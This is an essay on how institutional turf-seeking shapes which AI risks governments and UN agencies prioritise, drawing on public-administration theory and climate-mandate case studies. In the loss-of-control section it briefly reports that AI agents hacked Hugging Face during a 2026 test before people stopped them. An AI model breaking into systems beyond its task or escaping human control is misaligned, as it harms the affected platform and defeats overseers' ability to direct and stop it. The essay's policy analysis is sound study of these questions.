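# How institutional turf-seeking shapes which AI risks get put on the agenda

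## The question, the institutions and the argument

Turf-seeking is the effort by public bodies to keep or expand the tasks they regard as their own, along with the money, staff and authority that come with them. Political scientists have studied it mostly in national bureaucracies and international organisations. It may also help to explain which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) governments attend to. In November 2023 the British government founded an AI Safety Institute to explore "all the risks", which it described in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* as ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would not focus on bias. In September 2026 a scientific panel that the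 UN General Assembly had set up a year earlier published its first thematic brief, on loss of control, though it could have started with almost any topic.

The question is what decides such choices. The severity of the risks cannot decide them alone, because people disagree about how severe the risks are. Michelle Donelan, the minister who presented the British institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), wrote in her foreword that some AI risks already harm people while the existence of others is contentious. When people disagree like this, other considerations can sway a decision, and the interests of the institution making it are an obvious candidate.

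### Terms

An organisation's turf is the set of tasks it treats as its own, with the money, staff and authority that go with them. Its mandate is what its creators have formally authorised it to do, and its competence is the skills, tools and legal powers it already has. These can differ, as they did in the British institute from the start. It had a broad mandate to evaluate advanced AI systems, do research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. But ministers gave it no regulatory powers and no say over whether a company releases a model. That limited its competence to testing models, which its scientists can do when companies let them, and in practice this testing is its turf.

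A principal is whoever funds and directs an organisation. The British institute's principal is the technology secretary. While he held that post, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models from any source. International organisations have many principals, because each member state is one, and some member states have far more influence than others.

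Framing means describing a problem so that some causes and remedies stand out and others drop from view. It can happen in something as dry as a definition. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train the models. A reader who starts from such a definition will tend to look for the fault in the system and less in the company's decisions. (Salvaggio concedes that one passage of the report does blame design and deployment decisions for most harm.)

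The agenda is the list of problems that officials are seriously attending to at a given time. It is always much shorter than the list of problems they know about.

### Three classes of risk

Near-term harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, false information and job loss. The British founding paper's examples include a chatbot that gives biased advice. Catastrophic misuse means people using AI to cause mass harm, such as by getting a model's help to develop a chemical weapon.

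The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident that prompted the brief took place between May and July 2026. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), AI agents (software that carries out tasks independently for a user) hacked the online platform Hugging Face during a test initiated by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. People stopped the agents, so this was at most a partial loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, argued that it still combined the three conditions researchers had warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

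Officials group risks somewhat differently. The British government put fraud, a near-term harm by the definition above, under "security", together with child sexual abuse and chemical and biological weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, an article on the panel's July report, likewise grouped fraud with cyberattacks and biological threats, as things people could exploit AI to do. An institute that turns to "security" may therefore have given up bias and kept fraud, rather than abandoning near-term harms as a class.

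### The institutions

A safety institute is a taxpayer-funded government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. DSIT, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, planned £66 million for its institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, equal to two years of funding at £60 million a year. According to DSIT, the institute has just over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, produced a first report on trends in frontier AI, and developed Inspect, an open-source platform for running evaluations. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October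 2026 it was called CAISSI, a name ending in "Super Intelligence". CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Standards bodies write agreed technical or management rules. The ones that matter most for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the paired European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress funds NIST. ISO is funded by fees from its national members and sales of its standards, and CEN-CENELEC by members' fees and a contribution from the European Commission. The experts who draft the standards mostly do so on their employers' time, and many of those employers are companies. They produce documents that firms can follow and auditors can check. NIST's web page on its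 AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), which now carries the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, also lists research, testing and evaluation alongside guidelines and standards. NIST is also CAISI's parent, so the same organisation includes both a standards body and a safety institute.

UN agencies are funded by set contributions from member states and by voluntary gifts, which donors often tie to particular projects. They produce recommendations, technical standards, and training and advice for governments. The two that lead on AI are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose older work is in telecommunications, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, which has a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The scientific panel's 40 experts, by contrast, serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings,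 although ITU and UNESCO staff belong to the secretariat that supports them.

### The argument from turf

The suspicion that turf shapes the AI agenda rests on four premises.

1. Motive: institutions act to protect or enlarge their resources, autonomy and standing.
2. Discretion: they have leeway over which problems they take up and how they describe them.
3. Uneven fit: AI risks differ in how well they match the competence that institutions already have.
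4. Influence: what institutions take up shapes what governments attend to.

If all four hold, the agenda has a skew, meaning a lasting gap between the attention a risk gets and the attention it should get under some stated baseline. The direction of the skew is also predictable, with risks that suit existing institutions getting too much attention and risks that suit none of them getting too little.

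The conclusion depends on every premise. Officials who had the motive but no discretion would do what ministers told them. If every risk suited every institution equally well, officials would still compete, but nobody could predict which risks would be neglected. If the institutions had no influence, the pattern would be confined to their own work programmes.

Support for motive and discretion comes mainly from research on international organisations. Liu (2026), a political scientist at Harvard, argues that their officials adapt to new problems, including AI, to win resources, attention and recognition from the most powerful member state. They do this by hiring staff and assigning tasks, which lets them change what an organisation does without waiting for states to rewrite its mandate. Whether this applies as well to a national institute inside a ministry is less clear, because a minister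 can change the institute's priorities by press release. Institutions with this motive also won't want every new task, because one that comes without money or invites blame can leave them worse off.

The uneven fit between risks and institutions' skills is easier to see in AI. To find out whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester needs chemistry, secret knowledge and access to the model. The British founding paper argued that only governments can run tests on national security matters, because of the sensitive knowledge involved. Testers can also study loss of control in the laboratory, at least in part, by checking whether a model deceives its operators or can copy itself. Discrimination is harder to test for, because much of it appears only after an employer or a benefits office has started using a system. The paper's plan was to study such harms partly after deployment,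 from usage data and incident reports. So if the argument is right, an institute whose main skill is testing models should lean towards misuse and loss of control. UNESCO, which has an ethics recommendation but no comparable testing operation, should lean towards discrimination and rights, and a standards body towards whatever an auditor can check.

Some institutions seem to assess AI in terms of the tools they already have. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) found that existing UN instruments offer a strong foundation for governing AI and recommended presenting them to member states as a "combined toolbox". It was written by a group of over 40 UN entities led by ITU and UNESCO. The group was assigned to survey existing instruments, which weakens this evidence, but the assignment came from committees of the UN system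 itself.

The claim that institutions influence the agenda has the least support. Salvaggio calls the UN's assessment a reference point for AI governance worldwide and expects its blind spots to pass into policy, but that is a forecast. The agenda can also shape an institution's work, as when a government already worried about biological weapons pays its institute to test for them. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether the government's concern or the institute's work came first.

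Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Institutions differ in competence, so their leanings could cancel out, for example if UNESCO emphasizes discrimination while a safety institute emphasizes biological weapons. The agenda is skewed only if the institutions that lean one way have more influence, or if some risk falls outside every institution's competence. The argument could also be circular. Anyone who infers an institution's competence from the risks it chose will always find a match, so the evidence of competence, such as hiring records, budgets and legal powers, has to predate the choice.

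### Four rival accounts

Other things could produce the same choices, and turf-seeking deserves credit only for what they leave unexplained.

Perhaps institutions follow their principals. In that case, priorities should change on instruction and soon after the principal changes, even when the change takes tasks away from the institution or ignores what its staff do best. Turf-seeking officials would act before anyone told them to, and would delay carrying out orders that shrank their territory. The timing in Britain fits the explanation based on principals better, because a Conservative government founded the institute with the broad remit and a Labour minister narrowed it. CAISI may provide another test. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If CAISI changed its subject soon after that request,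 the change would be hard to attribute to turf-seeking. But both explanations can be true. In an earlier draft of the same study, Liu found that organisations expanded only into problems their major principals cared about, but that officials started the expansion without a direct order from states.

A kinder reading is that institutions divide the work sensibly, each taking the risks it handles best. The British institute promised in its founding paper to collaborate with existing organisations to avoid duplication. Kyle gave the same reason for leaving out bias, writing that his department was dealing with it elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. If this reading is right, a risk that one institution drops will be taken up by another, with staff and money assigned to it. Turf-seeking predicts that some risks will be left to no one, while several institutions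 will pursue the same risks because those bring funds and prestige.

The staff-training account holds that people see the problems their education taught them to see, whether or not self-interest is involved. A body full of machine-learning researchers and security specialists will therefore find technical and security risks. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, said at the renaming that its focus had been on security from the start and that it had built a team of scientists to evaluate serious risks. If the account is right, institutions with similar staff should choose similar risks even when their funders want different things, and should stick to those risks even when it costs them money. But managers choose whom to hire, and on Liu's account hiring is one way officials enlarge an organisation's scope. A match between staff and subject is therefore weak evidence for the training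 account unless the staff were there before the organisation took up the subject.

Finally, institutions may react to events. Many institutions, whatever their area of competence, should then pay more attention to a risk at about the same time after an incident, and less as the memory fades. Attention could also jump if institutions were seeking turf, but each should then find in the incident a case for its own kind of work. The panel's brief came out within months of the Hugging Face breach. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* places the new British funding against a background of security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had put governments under pressure. But reaction to events fits the funding only partly, because the incidents were breaches of computer security. The Treasury's package included £130 million for cyber defence,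 but its largest single item under AI security was £165 million for protection against biological threats.

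## Why agencies seek turf, and why they sometimes refuse it

Scholars have argued since the 1960s that public agencies have a motive to seek turf, but they disagree about what that motive is. Economists first proposed territory and budgets. Later writers proposed autonomy, interesting work, reputation, and the authority that comes from expertise. Each of these motives would lead an agency to treat a new risk differently, and some would lead it to refuse responsibility for the risk.

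### Territory

The economist Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, assumed only that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time. The paper condensed a theory he later published in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He wrote that each bureau tries to "stake out, defend, and expand" a territory of policy connected with its social function. The borders are vague and keep moving, because what one bureau does changes what its neighbours have to deal with. Downs thought fights over territory were often rational, even though they can look like vanity, because a bureau that leaves a shared question to others has to live with decisions that nobody coordinated with it.

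The same motive can make policy too narrow. Officials who dislike turf fights may write a policy that stops short of another bureau's territory even though the problem extends into it, or two bureaus may ignore each other. Downs's theory therefore predicts that bureaus will compete for the parts of a new risk that are close to their existing work and leave gaps where their territories meet. He also expected officials' biases to produce policies that are simpler, more conservative and less attentive to uncertainty than they should be, especially under time pressure. If he was right, loss of control is an awkward subject for an established bureau because so much about it is uncertain.

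### Budgets

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials try to maximise their bureau's total budget, rather than its territory. He argued that salary, power, patronage and public reputation all rise with the budget, and that even an official who cares mainly about the public interest needs money to pursue it. His argument depends more on a second assumption, that a bureau offers its sponsor, typically a legislature, a whole programme for a whole budget. The sponsor can only accept or reject the offer, whereas a firm's customers can buy its output by the unit.

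Let Q be the bureau's output, for example the number of AI models it tests in a year. The most the sponsor would pay for that output is

B = aQ − bQ²

where a is the value of the very first bit of output and b sets how quickly further output loses value. The lowest cost of producing it is

C = cQ + dQ²

where c is the cost of the first bit of output and d sets how quickly costs rise. Output is efficient when one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. That means a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, which gives Q = (a − c)/2(b + d). A bureau that wants the largest budget goes on past this point until the budget only just covers the cost. Setting B equal to C and dividing by Q gives Q = (a − c)/(b + d), which is exactly twice the efficient output.

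With a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 1, the efficient output is 15 units, but the bureau produces 30. At 15 units, the sponsor gets work it values at 1,275 for a cost of 825, a gain of 450. At 30 units, value and cost are both 2,100, so the gain is zero. The last unit costs about 100 and is worth about 40. The sponsor still accepts because its only alternative is no output, which would also leave it with no gain.

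The bureau produces double the efficient output only if its costs are high enough to limit it. If c is 10 and d is zero, the bureau could cover its costs up to 90 units, but the total the sponsor will pay peaks at 50 units, so the bureau stops there, just above the efficient output of 45. The waste is now in the price, since the sponsor pays 2,500 for work that could be done for 500. Niskanen expected that such a bureau would not help anyone find out its true costs. In his own numerical example, a competitive industry produces 100 units, while a bureau produces 167 if it pays all its suppliers the same price and 200 if it can pay each the least they would accept.

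In the model, a new risk raises *a*, the value the sponsor puts on the bureau's work. If *a* goes from 100 to 120, the efficient output rises from 15 to 20, but the bureau's output rises from 30 to 40 and its budget from 2,100 to 3,200. Officials therefore gain a lot by persuading the sponsor that a risk is serious, and Niskanen expected them to spend a significant part of their time on promotion.

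The model so far gives the bureau no reason to promote one risk over another, as long as the sponsor will pay. A preference arises only if costs differ between risks. Take two risks that the sponsor values equally, one close to the bureau's competence (c = 40) and one far from it (c = 70). The familiar risk supports a budget of 2,100 and the unfamiliar one only 1,275, so the bureau has reason to promote the familiar one. But the efficient output is also lower for the unfamiliar risk, at 7.5 units instead of 15. A bureau that favours risks it already handles well may therefore just be using money sensibly, so this preference alone is not evidence of turf-seeking.

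### Objections to the budget model

The all-or-nothing offer works only if the sponsor can't bargain. A sponsor that knew the costs and could choose the quantity would order 15 units and pay 825. Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983), examined the range of bargains a bureau and a legislature might strike and found that budget-maximising officials need not produce too much, and that the growth of government depends mainly on the legislature. Dunleavy, in *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (2019), wrote that the early models assumed a "woefully uninformed legislature or ministers". That assumption may be more plausible for AI than for roads or pensions, because few ministers could say what a competent test of an advanced model ought to cost. Even without knowing the right price, though, a minister can change how much testing to order.

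It is also unclear why officials should want the budget so much, since they can't keep the money. The political scientist James Q. Wilson stressed in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that an agency cannot lawfully keep its earnings for the private benefit of its members. According to study notes on his *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, Niskanen later changed the bureau's aim from the total budget to the discretionary budget, which is what remains after the agency has paid for its output. In the example above, that remainder is largest at the efficient output of 15 units, where the bureau has 450 to spend as it likes. The bureau no longer produces too much, but the sponsor still overpays. Because a small change in the assumed motive changes the theory's main prediction this much, the theory is not very reliable until somebody has established the motive.

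### Interesting work and a good name

One difficulty is that "budget" can mean either the money a bureau spends on itself or the money for the whole programme it runs. *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (Dunleavy 1985) points out that Downs and Niskanen both switch between these meanings. A senior official in a welfare department gains little from an extra billion that goes straight to claimants.

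Dunleavy went on to argue that senior officials care most about the status and quality of their work. They like advising ministers in small units close to power, and will hand routine or troublesome work to other bodies even if their own budgets shrink. He called this bureau-shaping. Applied to AI, it suggests that senior officials would want to brief ministers on loss of control, because the topic is new and important, and would happily let others handle complaints from people turned down by a benefits algorithm. Near-term harms could then get less attention, even in a department with the skills to deal with them.

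The evidence for this is mixed. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, used interviews with 77 serving and retired senior officials from four British departments to test whether bureau-shaping explained the Next Steps agencies, the semi-separate bodies that took over much of the running of public services from 1988. They judged that it fitted better than budget maximising, but that politicians had done more than officials to create the agencies. Some officials enjoyed management. Department heads, who on Dunleavy's account should have escaped it, ended up with more of it, while people several grades below them did most of the detailed policy work. The sample over-represents the top grades, but those are the officials the theory is about.

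Reputation is a broader motive. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define it as a set of beliefs about an organisation's capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by many audiences. These audiences may judge an agency's technical skill, its results, its respect for procedure or its morals, and an action that satisfies one audience can disappoint another. A strong enough reputation gives officials some independence from politicians. US Post Office officials led the push for the anti-pornography law of 1873 and the Anti-Lottery Law of 1890, with support from moral reform groups. When President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried after 1905 to use this policing power against their political opponents, the postal officials refused.

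An agency that guards its reputation should take up a new risk if its audiences already think it is good at handling similar ones, and avoid the risk if a failure would damage what they admire about the agency. This theory covers more cases than one based on budgets, but almost any decision will please some audience, so anyone testing it has to say beforehand which audience the officials care about and what that audience values.

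### The power to define the problem

International organisations are a harder case for all these theories, because states created them and could presumably close them. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), argued that these organisations nevertheless have their own authority, which comes more from their expertise and people's respect for impersonal rules than from money. For instance, the World Bank's influence over development policy has been far greater than its share of aid money would suggest.

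Organisations use this authority to classify people. The UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee shapes decisions about who gets protection. The World Bank has criteria for telling peasants from farmers or day labourers, which matter because the Bank treats only some of these groups as having knowledge worth consulting. Organisations also fix the meaning of broader terms. When UN bodies argued that security meant the safety of individuals as well as states, and that threats to it could be economic or environmental, they gave themselves grounds to act on many more subjects.

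Such ideas can lead an organisation to expand without anybody intending it. Barnett and Finnemore describe how training foreign police forces leads to reforming the courts that try the suspects, and from there to lawyers and a code of law. The early argument over what kind of problem a new risk poses is therefore especially important. An organisation that gets AI classified as a question of ethics, or of telecommunications, makes it much more likely that its own staff will be treated as the experts.

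Barnett and Finnemore accepted that organisations care about resources and turf, but saw no reason to presume that these concerns dominate. They pointed out that many officials at NATO and the OSCE, the European security organisation, had opposed enlarging their own organisations. They thought the staff's professional norms often mattered more. Liu, by contrast, found that officials expand into areas their main funder cares about, whatever they themselves think is important.

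### Unwelcome tasks

Wilson gave the fullest account of why an agency would turn down work. *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) summarises his view that executives guard their organisation's turf, try to preserve its autonomy, build political support and struggle for resources. These aims can conflict, because a new task may bring money but also critics, rivals and closer supervision. Wilson thought executives would often give up the money. He also held that an agency builds its culture around its most important tasks, so staff may see a different kind of task as a threat to what they do well.

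Many of his examples appear in policy consultant and blogger davekasten's essay on the book. The FBI did not want funds to investigate narcotics, because nobody could solve the drug trade the way its agents could solve a kidnapping. According to a Goodreads review, its director, J. Edgar Hoover, also feared that the work would corrupt his agents. The Social Security Administration had been good at sending pensions out on time, and its staff had welcomed longer opening hours. Then Congress made the agency responsible for disability benefits, and its staff had to decide who was really disabled. Morale collapsed, and the agency missed deadlines and quarrelled constantly with Congress.

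These tasks were hard to do well, and disability benefits also made the agency enemies and blurred its purpose. The theory that agencies maximise their budgets has particular trouble explaining why the Department of Agriculture tried to give up the food stamp programme, which was two-thirds of its budget. It explains just as poorly why the armed services accepted lower budgets in return for less oversight from the Pentagon.

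In another of Wilson's cases, an agency neglected part of its job without openly refusing it. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, had a mandate that covered both safety and health. Its inspectors concentrated on breaches of safety rules, which were easy to identify and write up but often minor, and did less about health hazards, which were more serious but harder to measure. Institutions may be more likely to refuse AI risks this way than openly, since they can list a risk in their founding documents and then hardly work on it.

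Wilson chose his cases for variety, so they show that agencies refuse tasks but not how often. They still change what turf-seeking predicts. Defending turf includes keeping out work that would spoil the rest, so a turf-seeking agency should neglect some risks even when money comes with them. This makes the theory easier to abuse, because someone can now call both expansion and refusal turf-seeking and never be wrong. Analysts therefore have to settle what makes a task unwelcome before the agency chooses, just as they must with the evidence of competence. The relevant features are how hard the task is to do well, whom it would antagonise, and how far it is from what the staff already do.

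### Risks that bring blame and no credit

Some tasks offer an agency almost no chance of looking good. Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* cites a passage about the FDA, the US drug regulator, from Wilson's book. The FDA was wary of approving any medicine that might later prove harmful, because the public would then denounce the agency. People harmed by an approved drug know which agency approved it, but people who would have recovered on a drug that came too late rarely find out.

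Preventing an AI catastrophe has the same problem in a worse form. Suppose a task brings an agency funding worth M. If the agency succeeds, it gets credit worth S, but only with probability v, because people may never notice. With probability p there is a failure that people blame on the agency, at a cost of L. Taking the task is worthwhile if

M + vS > pL

For a disaster that doesn't happen, v is close to zero. If M is 10, L is 200 and p is one in ten, the agency can expect to lose 20 in blame and gain 10 in funding, so it will decline. To persuade it to accept, its sponsor would have to more than double the funding or reduce the blame by sharing responsibility.

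The three classes of AI risk differ in how easily an agency can show that its work prevented harm. Police who stop a fraud can point to an arrest, and a regulator who wins a discrimination case can point to compensation, although it may have antagonized the employer. An agency working to prevent catastrophic misuse can sometimes point to a foiled plot. But if an agency delays a model because of loss-of-control risk and nothing happens, the company can say that nothing would have happened anyway.

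Agencies can study loss of control without taking responsibility for it. Tests and reports can be counted, and an agency gets credit for them whether or not a disaster was ever coming. It exposes itself to blame when it certifies that a model is safe or decides whether to stop it. The British institute tests models but has no say over their release, which by this reasoning is a comfortable position. Ministers gave it that position, though, so the arrangement isn't evidence of the institute's own preferences. If agencies seek turf in this way, we should expect a good deal of research on loss of control and few agencies volunteering for the power to intervene.

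A visible failure can make an agency more willing to take on a risk it would otherwise refuse, because sponsors then offer more money and the blame for what has already happened falls on whoever was responsible at the time. The safest time for an agency to take up a dangerous subject is therefore just after an incident, when it is too late to prevent the harm.

There may also be tasks that no agency will take. Downs's example was the elimination of the American "crime syndicate", which he thought required deeper agreement among an agency's members than most agencies could create. The Goodreads review lists organised crime among the work that Hoover refused because he feared corruption and loss of focus. In both explanations, agencies avoid a serious problem because taking it on would put the agency itself at risk.

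### Telling turf-seeking from other motives

An official may promote a risk for personal advancement. Downs called such people climbers and noted that they can win promotion, enlarge their current job, or move to a better one elsewhere. Their interests usually match their agency's, but they can differ, for example when a minister proposes to fold a unit into a larger department and give its head a grander title. A climber will accept the proposal, while a defender of turf will resist it. If the agency keeps claiming the same tasks under a new head, personal ambition is a poor explanation for those claims.

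Capture means that an agency serves the industry it deals with. It can also lead the agency to expand. Niskanen expected a bureau's suppliers to help promote its work, and companies that sell computing power or testing services to a safety institute would be in that position. A better test of capture is whether the agency accepts a task that would enlarge it but cost the industry money, such as licensing AI models. A captured agency will refuse, but so might one that fears blame, because it would have to answer for the models it licensed. Collecting compulsory incident reports would distinguish the two more clearly, since companies may dislike it but it exposes the agency to much less blame. An agency that refuses to collect them even when given the money looks captured.

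Sincere belief is the hardest explanation to separate from turf-seeking. Downs's zealots want power partly for its own sake and partly to advance a cause, like Billy Mitchell, the campaigner for military aircraft. A sincere believer should be willing to let a better-equipped rival have the task, and should keep working on it after the funding has gone. What the person wrote before taking the job is also useful evidence. But Downs observed that bureaus prefer to recruit people who already share their goals. Every scientist in an institute may sincerely think that loss of control is the most important risk, while the managers hired them because that belief suited the institute. Both explanations would then be right, sincere belief for the staff and turf-seeking for the organisation.

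Researchers disagree about how to find out why agencies seek or refuse turf. Dunleavy relied almost entirely on budget figures. Marsh and colleagues defended asking officials directly, against the objection that people tidy up their motives afterwards. Milton Friedman had reportedly compared asking businessmen to explain their decisions with asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. Documents written before a decision, such as funding bids and internal minutes, partly avoid this problem. But they show what an agency wanted better than what it avoided, because officials who never bid for a task usually leave no record of that choice. A researcher working from published plans will therefore tend to find expansion, even where refusal is just as common.

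## Mandate expansion: how refugee, migration and development agencies took up climate change

Mandate expansion happens when an organisation takes up work outside its original mandate, whether or not its creators formally change that mandate. The best-studied case is climate change. In *Displacement, Development, and Climate Change* (2016), the political scientist Nina Hall compared how three international agencies took it up. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, protects people who have fled persecution in their own countries. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) started in 1951 by resettling displaced people and migrants from post-war Europe. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), founded in 1965, gives developing countries technical and financial help. None of the three was founded with a mandate for climate change.

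Hall looked for change at five levels: rhetoric (what an agency's head says in public), policy (its strategies and position papers), structure (its units and staff), operations (its work on the ground) and mandate (its formal authorisation from member states). An agency that has changed only its rhetoric hasn't expanded much, because a speech costs almost nothing, while hiring and projects take money and a new mandate needs the consent of states.

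### How far each agency moved

UNHCR, UNDP and IOM all changed their rhetoric at about the same time. *Climate Change, Disasters and Displacement* (Goodwin-Gill and McAdam 2017) reports that in October 2007 António Guterres, then head of UNHCR, became the first High Commissioner to name climate change as a cause of displacement in an opening statement to the agency's Executive Committee. UNDP's head made climate central to a speech to his board that year, and IOM held a seminar on migration and the environment in February. The British government had just published the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, and the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, released its fourth report in 2007. An IOM official told Hall that the IPCC report made the issue "very hard to deny" (*How IOM Reshaped Its Obligations on Climate-Related Migration*).

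This timing looks more like a reaction to events than three separate bids for turf. But each agency described the problem so that its own kind of work was part of the answer. Guterres wanted protection for people displaced by disasters. UNDP presented warming as a threat to development. IOM argued that migration could be a good way to adapt to climate change and that states should make it easier.

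UNHCR published its first paper on climate and displacement in 2008. In the same year, UNDP produced a climate strategy that described UNDP as the UN agency best placed to work on climate change. IOM followed with a nine-page brief in May 2009, but its most useful policy document may have been the definition of an "environmental migrant" that it had presented at the 2007 seminar. The definition covered people who were forced to move by environmental change and people who chose to, whether temporarily or permanently, within their own country or abroad. Hall notes that the definition was intentionally broad and gave IOM a lot of flexibility.

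UNDP changed its structure the most. It sent 26 climate specialists to offices in the least developed countries, and its gender unit set up a three-person climate team. IOM had one official in charge of the subject, supported by two policy officers, and about ten other staff working on climate, the environment and disasters. UNHCR created an internal task force in 2008. Nine years later, Goodwin-Gill and McAdam found that it still had no overall strategy, and that some of the people they interviewed were surprised to learn how much climate-related work it did. According to UNHCR's *Environment, Disasters and Climate Change*, it has since made one official responsible for advancing that work. The UN Secretary-General prompted some of this restructuring by asking all UN agencies to appoint climate contacts before the Copenhagen summit of 2009.

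Operations are harder to compare, because the agencies relabelled old work. UNDP had no projects on adaptation (helping people cope with a changing climate) in the early 2000s and 193 by October 2013. IOM's director general said in 2010 that it had carried out about 500 projects for victims of environmental degradation in the previous decade, at a cost of $280 million. But much of that decade came before IOM had a climate policy. In 2009 its headquarters had asked 40 country missions for anything related in some way to climate and the environment, and the resulting 300-page compendium included reforestation in Haiti and jobs for young people in Senegal. UNHCR had been helping people displaced by disasters since at least 1999, often without its staff thinking about climate change. Counting projects under the new label would therefore overstate how much IOM and UNHCR had changed.

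The agencies differed most clearly on mandate. In 2008, UNDP's board endorsed a plan that listed adaptation among the agency's tasks. IOM's member states refused in 2006 to pay for a small expert meeting, and some complained of "mandate creep" in 2008. By 2010 they had agreed to make climate change and migration the subject of IOM's main policy forum in 2011, which Hall calls a sign of state support. She concludes that IOM acquired a formal mandate by gradually winning its members' tacit support.

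UNHCR failed to persuade states to give it a larger role in natural disasters. It proposed a 12-month trial in which it would normally lead the protection of people displaced by them, as it had already done in seven disasters since 2004. Many states welcomed the idea early in 2011, but by June most were unconvinced, and they postponed it. In December only five states supported developing a framework for people displaced across borders by disasters. Norway and Switzerland then pursued the subject outside UNHCR's committee, through the Nansen Initiative. In 2015, 109 states endorsed the initiative's non-binding conclusions.

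### What UNDP's leaders did

UNDP is the best case for seeing what individual leaders contributed, because five successive heads treated climate change differently. Hall's *Moving beyond Mandates* reconstructs their decisions from speeches, board papers and over fifty interviews.

William Draper, a former Wall Street banker who ran UNDP from 1986 to 1993, thought environmental damage was both a growing problem and a source of future business. UNDP became one of only three agencies with access to the Global Environment Facility, a $1.2 billion fund officially launched at the 1992 Rio summit. Draper also set up UNDP's first environmental unit. His successor, Gus Speth, a committed environmentalist, persuaded the board in 1996 to put sustainability at the centre of UNDP's mission. The Facility paid for most of the environmental work, so the unit could carry on whatever the board thought, but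 the unit had little influence over the rest of UNDP.

Mark Malloch-Brown reversed UNDP's course in 1999 because it was short of money and he thought it had spread itself across too many subjects that other agencies knew better. He closed the forestry programme, cut environmental posts at headquarters and concentrated on poverty and governance. People at outside meetings started asking UNDP's environmental staff, "why are you here?" He kept the climate projects that the Facility financed, because they cost UNDP's core budget nothing. These cuts do not fit a simple desire for more territory, but they may fit a desire to control the money he already had.

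Kemal Derviş, an economist who took over UNDP in 2005, gave no major speech on climate in his first year as he made his managers work through the evidence. From 2007 he argued that climate change threatened development as a whole, and UNDP's flagship report that year made the same case. Helen Clark, the former New Zealand prime minister who followed him in 2009, called UNDP the "UN agency with a climate and development mandate". She lobbied governments at Copenhagen for new climate funds and wanted UNDP to help distribute the money.

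The board endorsed Malloch-Brown's retreat from climate work and then the return to it under Derviş and Clark. Hall concludes that states followed the lead of UNDP's heads. But she acknowledges that she had no records of private meetings between UNDP and governments, so states may have pressed for these changes privately. They may also have favoured candidates whose opinions they already shared, which wouldn't appear in board minutes.

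### State pressure, real links and money

In *Money or Mandate?*, Hall (2015) considered three standard explanations of why international organisations get involved in climate politics: states want them to, climate change is really linked to their own subject, or funding is available. She found that none of these adequately explained why agencies responded so differently, and the histories of these three agencies suggest why.

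As far as the public record shows, states did not start the expansion. None of the people Hall interviewed about UNDP said that states had pushed it towards adaptation. When IOM's members wouldn't pay for its expert meeting, its staff got money for a seminar from the UN Population Fund. They later found an ally in Greece, but its support lasted only a year and depended largely on one representative. Guterres lobbied for years against the wishes of most governments. States were better at blocking expansion, as UNHCR found in 2011. This is compatible with Liu's finding that organisations expand only into problems their major funders care about, because funders can limit what an organisation takes on without telling it to expand.

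A real link between problems cannot explain the differences either. UNHCR and IOM faced the same link between climate change and displacement at the same time, but reacted differently. In slides on her book, Hall (2016) still called a strong link, as perceived by staff, a necessary condition for expansion. The role of perception helps explain the case of Malloch-Brown, who saw no core role for UNDP in environmental work even though his predecessor had. It also weakens the theory, because officials who want a new subject have an incentive to perceive a link. UNDP's own 2007 report helped build the link that the agency relied on.

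Money explains how much the agencies expanded better than it explains why they decided to expand. Hall doubts that UNDP would have developed almost 200 adaptation projects without new climate finance, and a single Japanese grant in 2008 was worth $92.1 million. But international funds for adaptation had existed since 2001, when Malloch-Brown still ran UNDP and adaptation was a low priority. UNHCR sought its disaster role without being assured of extra funding, and Guterres had to promise states that he would raise new money for it.

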